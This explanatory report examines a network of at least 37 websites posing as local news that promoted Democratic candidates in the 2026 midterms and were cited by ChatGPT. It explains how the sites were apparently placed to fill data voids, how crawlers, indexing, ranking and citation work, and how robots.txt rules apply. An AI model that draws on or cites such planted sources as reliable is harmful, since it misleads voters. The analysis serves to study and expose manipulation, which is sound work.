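# How a network of 37 pro-Democrat websites got cited by ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms

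## What was the network of 37 sites, and how was it found?

In September 2026 an unknown operator set up 37 websites, many made to look like local news outlets, that mostly promoted Democratic candidates in the US midterm elections. In October reporters at NPR, the American public radio network, asked ChatGPT questions about the races, and about half of its answers cited the sites.

ChatGPT is a chatbot made by the company OpenAI, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. It runs on a language model, a system trained to produce text by processing a very large body of writing. That training stops at some date, so when asked about a current election, ChatGPT often searches the web and bases its answer partly on the pages it finds. These searches depend on crawlers, programs that automatically fetch web pages for a search engine or an AI company. A citation is a link in the chatbot's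 answer to a page offered as a source.

According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), one of the questions NPR asked ChatGPT was which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District care about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat, Sean McCann, first and linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The site looked like a small newspaper for southwest Michigan, but it had published only 16 stories, all about McCann.

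### The parts of the network

The Beacon is one of ten "local news" sites in the network that each promote one Democrat in a competitive U.S. House race. It covers McCann's policy positions and record as a state legislator, though it says it reports on "the issues shaping lakeshore communities".

Each of the ten candidates is also the only subject of a second site, which publishes opinion articles urging people to vote for them. Someone researching McCann could find one site that seemed to report on him and another that endorsed him, and assume the two were unrelated. If the network includes all ten opinion sites, as Bot Mutiny's account implies, 20 of the 37 sites are about House races.

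Some of the other sites cover a whole state and are named after its nickname: the Wolverine State Report in Michigan, the Peach State Bulletin in Georgia, and the Tarheel State Report in North Carolina. In *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, a story for the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, Johnson (2026) described clusters of usually five or six sites per state, some presented as hard news and others as opinion. The state-level sites also cover races far down the ballot. The Wolverine State Report covers five candidates for city council, and other sites cover races for secretary of state, the official who runs elections in most states.

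Some of the offices, including judgeships, are nonpartisan, so "pro-Democrat" fairly describes the network as a whole but not every page.

Most of the sites were openly partisan, according to NPR, and linked to outside material, including the voting records of members of Congress. Readers would have found it much harder to discover who published the sites, or that the "local news" sites had no newsrooms.

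### From registration to news story

The operator set up the sites on 15 September 2026, seven weeks before Election Day, and posted articles in batches through September and October. On 14 October VisionHeight, an Israeli security company, published a blog post about the sites. CyberScoop published a story the next day, with an interview that added to the company's findings. NPR ran its own tests on 22 and 23 October and published its story on 30 October, four days before the vote.

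VisionHeight and NPR tested different sets of products. VisionHeight mostly researched the AI answers in Google search, although it also confirmed that Perplexity, an AI search service, had cited the Tarheel State Report. NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Google's chatbot Gemini and Google search. The match with the number of sites seems to be a coincidence. VisionHeight discovered the network and first described it, but public information about ChatGPT's use of the sites comes mainly from NPR.

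Little seems to have come out since. The local radio station WKZO reported on 4 November, the day after the election, that McCann had beaten the Republican incumbent, Bill Huizenga. That result doesn't show that the websites had any effect, because the national trend is enough to explain a Democratic win in one competitive Michigan district. Democrats were on course to retake the House, and WKJC's *ABC News Voter Polls explain how Democrats won the US House* (2026) attributed this to small gains across many groups of voters, President Trump's unpopularity and discontent with the economy. No published evidence shows that the Beacon moved any votes.

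### Why there are two counts

VisionHeight's blog post described a network of 37 websites in six states. Nitsan Daniel, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, then told CyberScoop that the operation extended to at least 14 states and 460 pages. Johnson lists the states as Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Michigan, Mississippi, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Texas, Virginia and Wisconsin. The sites targeted one or more House races in at least seven of those states.

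The larger figure counts pages and the smaller one counts sites, so the two cannot simply be compared. There are at least two ways to reconcile them:

- VisionHeight may have found more sites. If all 14 states had the usual five or six, the network would have had somewhere between 70 and 84 sites, with about six pages on each.
- VisionHeight may have looked harder at the sites it already had and found candidates from more states on them. In that case 460 pages over 37 sites comes to about 12 apiece, which is not far from the Beacon's 16 stories.

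Johnson paraphrases Daniel as saying that the company had "since discovered" the wider spread, which suggests that the network has more than 37 sites but doesn't prove it. NPR still worked from the group of 37 two weeks later, and the registration evidence linking the sites also concerns those 37. "At least 37" is probably the safest description of the network's size, and claims about a single operator are well supported only for that group.

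### The evidence for a single operator

Timing is the best reason to treat the 37 sites as one project. When a site's operator buys a domain name, the registry that keeps the master list of names records the time. The operator then normally obtains a digital certificate, which lets a browser confirm that it has reached the right site and encrypt the connection. Public logs record when each certificate was issued. Anyone can check both records, although a privacy service often hides the buyer's name.

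According to the registry and certificate data that Bot Mutiny cites from NPR's story, all 37 sites date from 15 September, and all but one were registered within an eight-minute period, or about one every 13 seconds. One would expect that pattern from a single customer ordering a list of names in bulk, and it would be very hard to get from unconnected campaign volunteers.

Andreas Sjöstedt, a co-founder of the forensics firm Erebus who had no part in VisionHeight's research, also gathered registry and certificate data on the sites. His work provides a second source for the timing, which is the evidence that is hardest to explain away.

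Still, the records show only that one person or organisation probably did the buying. A web agency could have left the same records by placing a single order for several clients. Other features make that less likely, though they are weaker evidence on their own. Johnson reported that the outlets cite one another and repeat nearly identical sentences about which candidate is the stronger choice hundreds of times, with small changes for each political issue. Separate clients of one agency might share a template, but they would have less reason to cite one another.

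The articles also went up in batches. VisionHeight thought the volume of these batches suggested that the operator may have used AI to fill out the material. That is plausible, but the volume is weak evidence for it. Even the larger count of 460 pages works out to about 15 a day over the month between the set-up and CyberScoop's story. Two or three people with a template could keep that up, particularly if many of the pages differed only in the name of the candidate and the issue. Batch posting suggests central planning more strongly than it suggests AI use.

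### VisionHeight as a source

VisionHeight sells threat intelligence, which is information about the servers, domain names and certificates that attackers use or are preparing to use. Its customers feed that information into their security systems. The company advertises that it can map a whole campaign from scattered pieces of infrastructure and spot threats weeks before an attack.

VisionHeight's earlier publications are of the same kind. One case study in its *Resource center*, by Daniel, covers the hacking group Berserk Bear. It begins with nine published traces of a destructive attack on Polish energy infrastructure and ends with 38 related pieces of infrastructure. Another, also by Daniel, covers a Chinese espionage campaign against telecommunications companies.

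VisionHeight specializes in working out which domains belong together, so its grouping of the 37 sites deserves some weight, especially alongside Sjöstedt's data. But the company also sells the detection of hidden campaigns, so a report about one is good advertising, and it gains if readers find the threat alarming. Its usual work has no bearing on whether a chatbot's answer changes anyone's vote. Its claims about domains and dates are therefore much more credible than its broader claims about influence, such as Daniel's suggestion to CyberScoop that the whole world is moving from fake sites that people read to fake sites that reach people through their AI.

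### Who ran it

The operator is unknown. VisionHeight does not attribute the sites to anyone, and NPR could not find or reach the people behind them. Daniel told CyberScoop that the operator's identity mattered less than how easily others, foreign or domestic, could copy the approach.

NPR also asked the people and groups that might have had a reason to pay for the sites. JoAnna Mendoza of Arizona, one of the Democrats the network promoted, said she was not behind the sites and did not know who was. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the party's campaign arm for House races, said in a phone call that it was not involved. McCann did not respond to requests for comment. Neither did American Bridge 21st Century, Tomorrow Together or House Majority PAC, three Democratic super PACs (political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates).

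These responses do little to narrow down who was behind the network. A denial from the House campaign committee covers only that committee, not the many consultants, donors and activists who work for the same candidates. Campaigns and committees ignore press requests for many reasons, especially in the last weeks before an election, so a failure to respond should not count as an admission.

The choice of candidates points to somebody who wanted Democrats to win, and the interest in city councils and judgeships suggests some familiarity with American local politics. Anything more about who built the network is a guess. The budget doesn't narrow the possibilities, because 37 ordinary domain names cost a few hundred dollars, which a party ally, a marketing firm trying out a product or a single enthusiast could afford.

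Reporters have had more success tracing other partisan sites that pass for local news, which researchers call pink slime sites. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) traced an earlier pro-Democrat set through a company name on the sites' "About Us" pages, and Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* tied at least six sites to the group One Nation in 2026 through disclosures in their Meta advertisements. (One of those six, the Peach State Post, is easy to confuse with this network's Peach State Bulletin.) A site that gets its readers through a chatbot's citations does not need to buy advertisements, so its operator can avoid those disclosures.

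## How does a web page become a source in a ChatGPT answer?

ChatGPT can normally cite a page only if a crawler has fetched it and a search index has stored it. When someone asks a question, the model may request a search, which returns a list of candidate pages. The model then reads passages from some of them, writes its answer and attaches links. OpenAI publishes an outline of this process but very little about how it selects pages. Most of what the public knows about the selection comes from outside researchers who have recorded ChatGPT's searches.

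### From the web to the index

According to OpenAI's guide for website owners, OAI-SearchBot gathers pages for ChatGPT's search results, while GPTBot gathers text that may be used to train future models. Another program, ChatGPT-User, visits pages when needed to answer a user's question. Site owners can allow or block OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot separately, but their rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because users' requests prompt its visits.

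An index is a stored collection of pages, arranged so that a search program can quickly find the relevant ones. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for software developers, describes a "cached" mode that searches saved web content and a "live" mode that accesses the internet. The guide doesn't give the size of the saved collection or how long a new site waits to be added. ChatGPT was citing the 37 sites about five weeks after the operator registered them, so their wait was no longer than that.

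A page can also reach ChatGPT through another company's search engine. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT sometimes uses outside search providers, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Microsoft's Bing as the provider for workplace and university accounts. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, writes in *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) that OpenAI previously used a mix of Bing and Google and has been less forthcoming about its search tools than its competitors. Nobody can tell from a citation alone which index supplied the page.

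### From the question to the search

A language model only produces text, so it searches the web by writing an instruction that the surrounding software carries out. Some models search much more often than others. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models through the companies' services for developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. If ChatGPT doesn't search, a new website cannot affect its answer. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may search on its own when a question would benefit from current information, which covers most questions about an election a few weeks away.

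The model then rewrites the question into search queries. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about the latest drugs that target a protein called CCR8 in cancer. ChatGPT first searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After reviewing the results, it runs a narrower search about one drug, "CHS-114 conference 2025". ChatGPT may also use the person's approximate location, so a question about restaurants "near me" becomes a search for restaurants in San Francisco. It could presumably add a place name to a question about "my" congressional race in the same way.

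In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed that ChatGPT rewrites users' questions into its own search queries. They put 80 questions to ChatGPT 20 times each and captured the search data that the website sends to the browser. With the GPT-5.5 Instant setting, ChatGPT sent an average of 1.45 queries per answer, and none matched the user's wording exactly. On a smaller set of questions, the slower GPT-5.4 Thinking setting averaged almost 12 queries over about three rounds of searching. A publisher who wants ChatGPT to find a page therefore has to match queries that the public never sees.

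### How ranking by meaning works

A search program must score pages against a query. One common method converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then treats two lists as vectors and measures how closely they point in the same direction. It multiplies them number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result, called cosine similarity, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

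Suppose somebody asks, "Which county board candidate wants cheaper rents?" Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no plain meaning, but imagine one with only three, which stand for candidates, housing costs and voting procedure. The question might come out as (3, 4, 0). Three invented passages compete:

| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| "Maria Lopez is running for the county board on a plan to bring down what tenants pay." | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 |
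| "Rents in the county rose 6 percent last year." | (0, 5, 0) | 0.80 |
| "The county board has three candidates this year, and polls open at 7 a.m." | (3, 0, 4) | 0.36 |

For the Lopez passage, the products add up to 3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0 = 24. Each list has a length of 5 (the square root of 9 + 16), so the score is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, and the Lopez passage ranks first. A search that only counted shared words would have ranked the passage about polling hours first, because it shares "county", "board" and "candidate" with the question. The Lopez passage shares only "county" and "board" and does not contain "cheaper" or "rents".

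The score does not reflect whether a passage is true, how old the site is or who paid for it. If one of Lopez's rivals has the same plan but no page mentions it, the search cannot return it, and the answer may name only Lopez. Researchers call a topic with so few pages a data void, and a new page on it can easily rank first.

Search systems often cut pages into short passages before scoring them, so one strong paragraph can be enough to get a page selected. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested citations using passages of roughly 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave the model the five that scored best. It scored passages by the words they shared with the query, and many commercial systems combine that with similarity of meaning. OpenAI doesn't publish its full method. It says only that ChatGPT ranks results by "multiple factors" meant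 to find relevant and reliable information, and that it doesn't guarantee anyone a place. Similarity of meaning is probably one of those factors, but its weight is unknown.

### From candidates to citations

Most pages that a search returns never appear in the answer. With GPT-5.5 Instant, Jiang and colleagues counted about 23 main candidates and 6.5 cited pages per answer. The cited pages include some supporting pages that ChatGPT attaches to a source but doesn't show separately. Amani and colleagues studied conversations donated by 310 ChatGPT users. They found that when ChatGPT searched, it got back about 43 addresses per prompt, and that it cited 13.3% of all the addresses returned.

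According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a model can run a search, and a reasoning model can also open a page and look for text within it. Each citation in the answer includes the page's address and title, and the character positions of the passage it belongs to. Developers can request the complete list of addresses the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations.

That documentation covers OpenAI's service for developers, and ChatGPT may behave differently. When Jiang and colleagues sent their 80 questions to both, the developer service's candidate pages included only 22.5% of the addresses that ChatGPT cited. The documentation is therefore more useful for understanding how the process works than for predicting which pages ChatGPT will cite.

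Jiang and colleagues also looked for features that separate cited pages from uncited ones. They used a measure that gives the chance that a randomly chosen cited page scores higher on the feature than an uncited one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. These were the results for GPT-5.5 Instant:

- How often the page turned up when they repeated the question: 0.65
- The length of the extract that the search returned: 0.63
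- The page's position in the results: 0.62
- How recently the page was published: 0.54, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance

None of these is a strong predictor. A high rank on Google doesn't seem to be necessary either, since five pages of Google results contained only 6.4% of the addresses that ChatGPT cited. The weak result for recency suggests that newness alone didn't give the 37 sites a great advantage, but the study's questions were general, and few probably resembled a question about a current local race.

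The results also varied a lot between runs. Of the candidate addresses that GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved for a question, 44.5% appeared in only one of the 20 runs, so two voters who type the same question may well see different sources.

### Training or retrieval?

A website can influence a chatbot through training or retrieval. During training, software adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model, and each page in the training text changes them only slightly, if at all. The numbers then stay fixed until the company trains or updates the model again. During retrieval, software finds a page when someone asks a question and adds its text to the model's input. The page can dominate that answer, but it doesn't change the numbers inside the model.

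The citations in October almost certainly did not come from "training" chatbots, as Johnson's CyberScoop story puts it. The sites were about five weeks old at the time, and companies normally finish collecting most training text months before they release a model. OpenAI's *Web search* guide records a test run of GPT-6 Astra on 10 September, five days before the operator registered the domains. If ChatGPT was running on that model or an older one in October, the original training could not have included the sites.

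The citations also suggest retrieval. In the donated ChatGPT conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, about 95% of cited addresses came from the search results. Products from different companies also cited the network within weeks of its launch. Web search easily explains this, whereas training would require several companies to have collected the pages and updated their models in the same few weeks.

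Researchers have had a similar argument about a Kremlin-linked network that publishes millions of little-read articles a year. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in a third of tested responses. Many people took this as a sign that the network had poisoned the models' training. According to *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), follow-up research by Alyukov and colleagues attributed such citations more to data voids.

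If the sites influence ChatGPT's answers through retrieval, that influence ends when the sites go offline or OpenAI removes them from its search results. Influence through training would be harder to undo, and it could still develop because GPTBot may have collected the articles for a future model. OpenAI says it may use a single crawl for both search and training when a site allows both of the company's main crawlers.

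### Which sources ChatGPT usually cites

On well-covered subjects, ChatGPT tends to cite established institutions. *Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) examined 15,942 citations in 1,140 answers about mental health from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview. Government sites made up 26.4% of ChatGPT's citations in English and Wikipedia 6.1%, while news media made up no more than 1%. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that, on political fact-checking questions, OpenAI's search models mostly cited fact-checking sites, followed by news outlets.

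Chatbots also cite obscure sites. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The 25 most cited domains received 23.8% of the citations, but 59.1% of all the domains were cited only once. ChatGPT cited the most sources, averaging 14.7 per answer, so it had more room for little-known ones. A detection program classified 7.3% of ChatGPT's sources as AI-generated. The true share may be higher, because the program missed almost a third of the articles in a test set from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written.

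Studies of source quality reach different conclusions depending on what they count. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) rated 96.2% of the news sources cited by OpenAI's models as high quality. It classed 85.2% of them as politically centrist, 14.5% as left-leaning and 0.3% as right-leaning. FDD put about 180 questions about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of the answers. That figure counts any answer with at least one such source, and FDD's definition includes the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera, which many journalists would not group with a network of fake Russian news portals. FDD also ended every prompt with an instruction to cite sources.

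We can't learn much from either figure about a site like the Kalamazoo Beacon. Quality ratings generally exist only for outlets that somebody has already reviewed, which a five-week-old site is unlikely to be. The topics in these studies also mostly have plenty of good pages for a search to find, while many city council races have hardly any.

### How well the citations support the claims

Links in ChatGPT's answers usually lead to real pages. Amani and colleagues found that invented addresses made up only 1–2% of citations across the chatbots they studied. But the linked pages don't always support the statements that cite them. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, in which about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support in the cited sources. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones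 may do better.

AI assistants have also had trouble with news. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters, including NPR, judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the European Broadcasting Union's study *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had serious problems with sourcing.

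In an example from FDD, ChatGPT answered a question about which parts of Gaza were under Israeli military control by saying that "more than 50%" of the territory was. A reader who followed its two links would have found articles with different figures in their headlines, 70% and about 81%. Those articles counted no-go zones and areas under displacement orders, which may explain some of the difference.

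*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on news questions and found no significant relationship between how often a model cited sources and how accurate it was. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% right, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and got 93.7% right.

### Why a citation doesn't prove influence

A cited page can support a sentence without having influenced what the model wrote. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if the page also helped produce it. A model that already knows from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can state this and then link to any retrieved page that agrees. The reader sees the same answer and link as if the model had learned the fact from the page.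 In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were added after the fact in this way.

Khan and Bhuyan tested this by having a model answer a question from five passages, copying four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asking again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the Ledger article was still there. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of the claims in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% in a set based on other web pages. They used a small open model, so these rates may not apply to ChatGPT.

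Pages can also shape an answer without being cited. Amani and colleagues found that 14% to 53% of claims in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok answers, depending on the product and setting, matched pages that the search had returned but the answer didn't cite. Older records of ChatGPT's searches may omit such pages. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined about 14,000 answers from several companies' search models and concluded that GPT-4o's logs seemed to list only the pages it cited.

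When ChatGPT put Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, it may have taken the substance of its answer from the Beacon. But McCann was a state legislator with a public record, so ChatGPT could also have drawn on its training or on a page it didn't cite, then linked to the Beacon because the site's wording matched the answer.

An experiment could help separate these possibilities. OpenAI's developer service lets users block up to 100 domains from a search, enough to cover all 37 sites. Someone could ask the same questions many times with the sites blocked and many times with them available, then compare which candidates appear in the answers and how they are described. The developer service only approximates ChatGPT, but a consistent difference would be much better evidence of influence than a count of links. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

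## What does a site gain by letting AI crawlers in?

A site gains little by explicitly allowing AI crawlers, because a site with no rules about them allows them by default. Allowing them helps mainly when competing sites block them, as many newspapers do.

According to Bot Mutiny, NPR found that the 37 sites explicitly allow a long list of AI crawlers. VisionHeight found that all of the sites allow crawlers from the major American AI companies. Johnson contrasted this with the many media websites that block such crawlers. Whether the permissions helped the network get into ChatGPT's answers depends on what OpenAI's crawlers would have done without them.

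### How robots.txt works

Since 1994, site owners have used robots.txt, a plain-text file at the top level of a domain, to give instructions to crawlers. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical internet standards, set out the current rules in *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (2022).

The file contains groups of rules. Each group starts with a "User-agent" line that names a crawler, followed by "Allow" or "Disallow" lines that show how the addresses they cover begin. A group with an asterisk instead of a name applies to every crawler that has no group of its own.

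If two rules in a group match the same page, the crawler follows the one with the longer path. Suppose a newspaper's file contains "Disallow: /" and "Allow: /news/". Every page's path starts with a slash, so the disallow rule matches the whole site. The crawler may still fetch a story at /news/mayor, because the allow rule also matches it and is longer. It may not fetch /sports/scores, which matches only the disallow rule.

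A crawler may fetch a page if no rule in the site's robots.txt matches it, if the file has no group that applies to the crawler, or if the site has no robots.txt.

Compliance is voluntary. Under the standard, crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". An owner who wants to enforce them has to set the server or a firewall to refuse the crawler's requests. Major AI crawlers still generally respect the file, according to tests by Liu et al. (2025) summarised in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025).

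### What each OpenAI crawler controls

According to OpenAI's guide, a site that blocks OAI-SearchBot, the search crawler, won't appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though ChatGPT may still show a navigational link to it. Changes to a site's robots.txt file take about 24 hours to take effect. A site can also block GPTBot, the training crawler, to opt out of having its content used for training, and the guide lists no effect on search.

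ChatGPT-User, the program that visits pages at a user's request, is harder to control. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reported that in December 2025 OpenAI removed wording that indicated ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt. According to the current guide, ChatGPT-User does not affect which pages can appear in search, so blocking only that program may achieve very little.

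### Three newspapers and their files

Imagine three local newspapers that have all covered the same county board race. The Harbor Times has a file with no mention of AI:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

No rule blocks the Harbor Times's published stories, so every crawler may fetch them. ChatGPT search can cite them, and GPTBot can collect them for training.

The County Courier blocks only OpenAI's training crawler:

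```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

No group here names OAI-SearchBot, and there is no asterisk group to cover unnamed crawlers, so the bot can fetch the whole site. ChatGPT search can cite the Courier as well as the Harbor Times.

The Valley Post blocks everything:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

The Valley Post should not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, except possibly as a navigational link. This file also blocks Google's and Bing's crawlers, so publishers who want to stay in ordinary search results usually block AI crawlers by name.

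Now suppose each paper adds the kind of explicit permission that the network used:

```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

This changes nothing about the published stories of the Harbor Times and the County Courier, but at the Valley Post, OAI-SearchBot now has its own group and no longer follows the general ban. The Wall Street Journal also blocks all bots by default and then lets in a few by name, including GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, according to *The New Readers* (ElBermawy, 2026), a study for Goodie, a company that tracks how often AI products mention brands. The Journal's owner has a licensing deal with OpenAI.

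### Did the network need explicit permission?

The 37 sites would have been just as open to AI crawlers without any AI rules, unless they also had a general ban like the Valley Post's. Permission also seems not to have been enough to get a site cited, since Gemini cited none of the sites in NPR's tests even though they presumably let Google in.

The permissions are more useful as evidence of what the operator wanted. In a survey of 11,100 pages for its *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), the web-scraping company Zyte found that only 1.8% had rules explicitly allowing AI crawlers, while 34.1% had a robots.txt file with no rules on AI. The choice is less unusual among newspapers, as 12% of the 100 newspaper sites Zyte checked explicitly allowed OAI-SearchBot.

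Explicit permission is also standard advice. An OpenAI help page for advertisers recommends adding allow lines for its crawlers. The operator may have followed similar advice, or used a template or an AI coding tool that added the lines. Somebody probably wanted chatbots to read the sites, but adding the lines takes no special skill.

A similar argument has come up over a Russian influence operation. Carl Miller, co-founder of a research unit at the British think tank Demos, led a study of how AI models handle material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, founded it, and the US and EU have sanctioned it. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) writes that 98% of the pages audited gave AI crawlers "unlimited text extraction".

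The researchers tested five models on 50 of the foundation's claims in English, German and French. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of the responses endorsed the material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. One of the researchers partly attributed the foundation's visibility to hundreds of small technical details on its pages. OpenAI replied that the study had used a retired model that was available only to developers.

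The 98% figure is less informative than it seems because neither account compares it with the rate for ordinary pages, and most of the web is open to AI crawlers anyway. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that only 9.1% of misinformation sites with a robots.txt file fully blocked any AI crawler, mostly because the rest had no rules about them.

Miller also doesn't say which setting the auditors measured. His description would fit "max-snippet:-1", an instruction in a page's code that lets search engines quote a passage of any length. Publishing software often adds it automatically, and both CyberScoop's story about the network and Bot Mutiny's article include it. If the auditors counted that instruction, their finding isn't evidence of manipulation. *Haversack of RAG*, from the security blog flyingpenguin, accepts that chatbots sometimes repeat the foundation's stories but disputes that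 Russia rigged the websites for AI.

### Could the sites' host have blocked crawlers by default?

Explicit permission would matter more if web hosts blocked AI crawlers from new sites unless the owner objected. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, seemed to be moving toward this when it announced that it would block AI crawlers by default if they came without permission or payment (Cloudflare, 2025). It can refuse a crawler's requests before they reach the site, even if the site's robots.txt allows that crawler.

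By the time the operator set up the network, Cloudflare had changed its approach. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker announced defaults for new domains that would start on 15 September 2026, which happens to be the date of the 37 sites. Cloudflare would block training crawlers and programs that fetch pages for a user, such as ChatGPT-User, but only on pages with advertisements. It would let in crawlers that index pages for search.

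Cloudflare narrowed the plan in August. According to Relevant Audience (2026), a new domain whose owner says it makes money from advertising now gets a setting that disallows AI training, and other new domains get no blocks. OAI-SearchBot fits Cloudflare's description of a search crawler, so it could have reached the network's pages under either version of the plan. Published accounts of the network don't name its host, so Cloudflare's rules may never have applied to it.

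The rules could matter more to the network's competitors. Some crawlers, including Microsoft's BingBot, gather pages for both search and training. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, explains that the companies behind such crawlers must now meet four disclosure conditions or lose access to sites that refuse training. If Microsoft failed to meet them, a newspaper on Cloudflare that only wanted to opt out of training could disappear from Bing too. ChatGPT sometimes uses Bing's results, so the newspaper might become harder for ChatGPT to find even though it had never blocked OAI-SearchBot.

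### How many newsrooms block AI crawlers?

Most large news sites block at least some AI crawlers. In January, Tobitt (2026) reported in *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* that 79% of almost 100 top British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler and 71% blocked at least one program that fetches pages for search or live answers.

Those totals combine several companies' crawlers, so they overstate how many sites ChatGPT search can't use. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* (2025), which seems to cover the same group of sites, gives figures for each crawler:

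| OpenAI crawler | Top news sites blocking it |
|---|---|
| GPTBot (training) | 62% |
| OAI-SearchBot (search) | 49% |
| ChatGPT-User (user requests) | 40% |

Blocking has spread quickly, and not just among the most famous titles. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues checked 4,079 sites classified by the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check. Among reputable news sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% blocked at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023, according to archived copies of the files. The average site blocked about 15. The researchers suggest that size may partly explain why reputable sites block more than misinformation sites, since popular sites have more staff and money for managing crawlers.

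Outside the news business, few sites block OpenAI's search crawler. Zyte found that 2.9% of the pages in its general survey blocked it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 6.5% of websites blocked ChatGPT-User, not far above the 4.0% that blocked Google's ordinary search crawler.

Publishers most often block AI crawlers to protect their income. An AI company that can take stories for free has less reason to pay for them, and readers who get their answer from a chatbot may never visit the publisher's site. Danielle Coffey, president of the News Media Alliance, a trade group, told publishers that without a way to opt out, "we cannot monetize our valuable content and pay journalists". Some publishers also worry that chatbots will misrepresent their work. The Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers* noted that others want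 to appear in AI answers. A few publishers block every AI company except one that has paid for a license.

FDD argues that these choices leave chatbots with worse sources, because premium newspapers in democracies often block crawlers or charge readers, while state media from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey is free. A network of partisan sites could benefit in the same way.

### Does blocking reduce citations?

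A publisher with no license probably gains from letting AI crawlers in, though the best available figures conflict and come from companies that sell marketing software.

cloro's *Do Sites That Block GPTBot Get Cited Less by ChatGPT?* (2026) examined 1,058 prominent domains. It divided each domain's ChatGPT citations by its appearances in Google's ordinary results, because some sites are better known than others. The median ratio was 0.394 among domains that let in OAI-SearchBot, or about four citations for every ten Google appearances, and zero among domains that blocked it.

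That result isn't clear evidence of the effect of blocking OAI-SearchBot. Domains that blocked it also had a very low median in Perplexity, 0.039 against 1.083 for the others, even though Perplexity doesn't use OpenAI's crawler. Many of them probably block Perplexity's crawler too, so the figures don't show the effect of each block separately.

The results for GPTBot are even harder to explain. Domains that blocked it had a median of 0.003 in ChatGPT, although according to OpenAI's guide, a site can block GPTBot and still appear in search results. At least three-quarters of these domains did not block OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, since 13.9% of all domains blocked GPTBot and only 3.4% blocked OAI-SearchBot. Perhaps sites that block crawlers are often news sites, which rank well on Google but which chatbots seldom cite. News made up less than 2% of the 31 million citations that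 ElBermawy studied.

ElBermawy's own comparison avoids some of this by following one newspaper across many AI products. The New York Times blocks all 13 major AI crawlers on his list. In his data from between October 2025 and July 2026, ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the Times, and Claude cited it once. Grok, whose developer publishes no crawler name to block, cited it 37,642 times.

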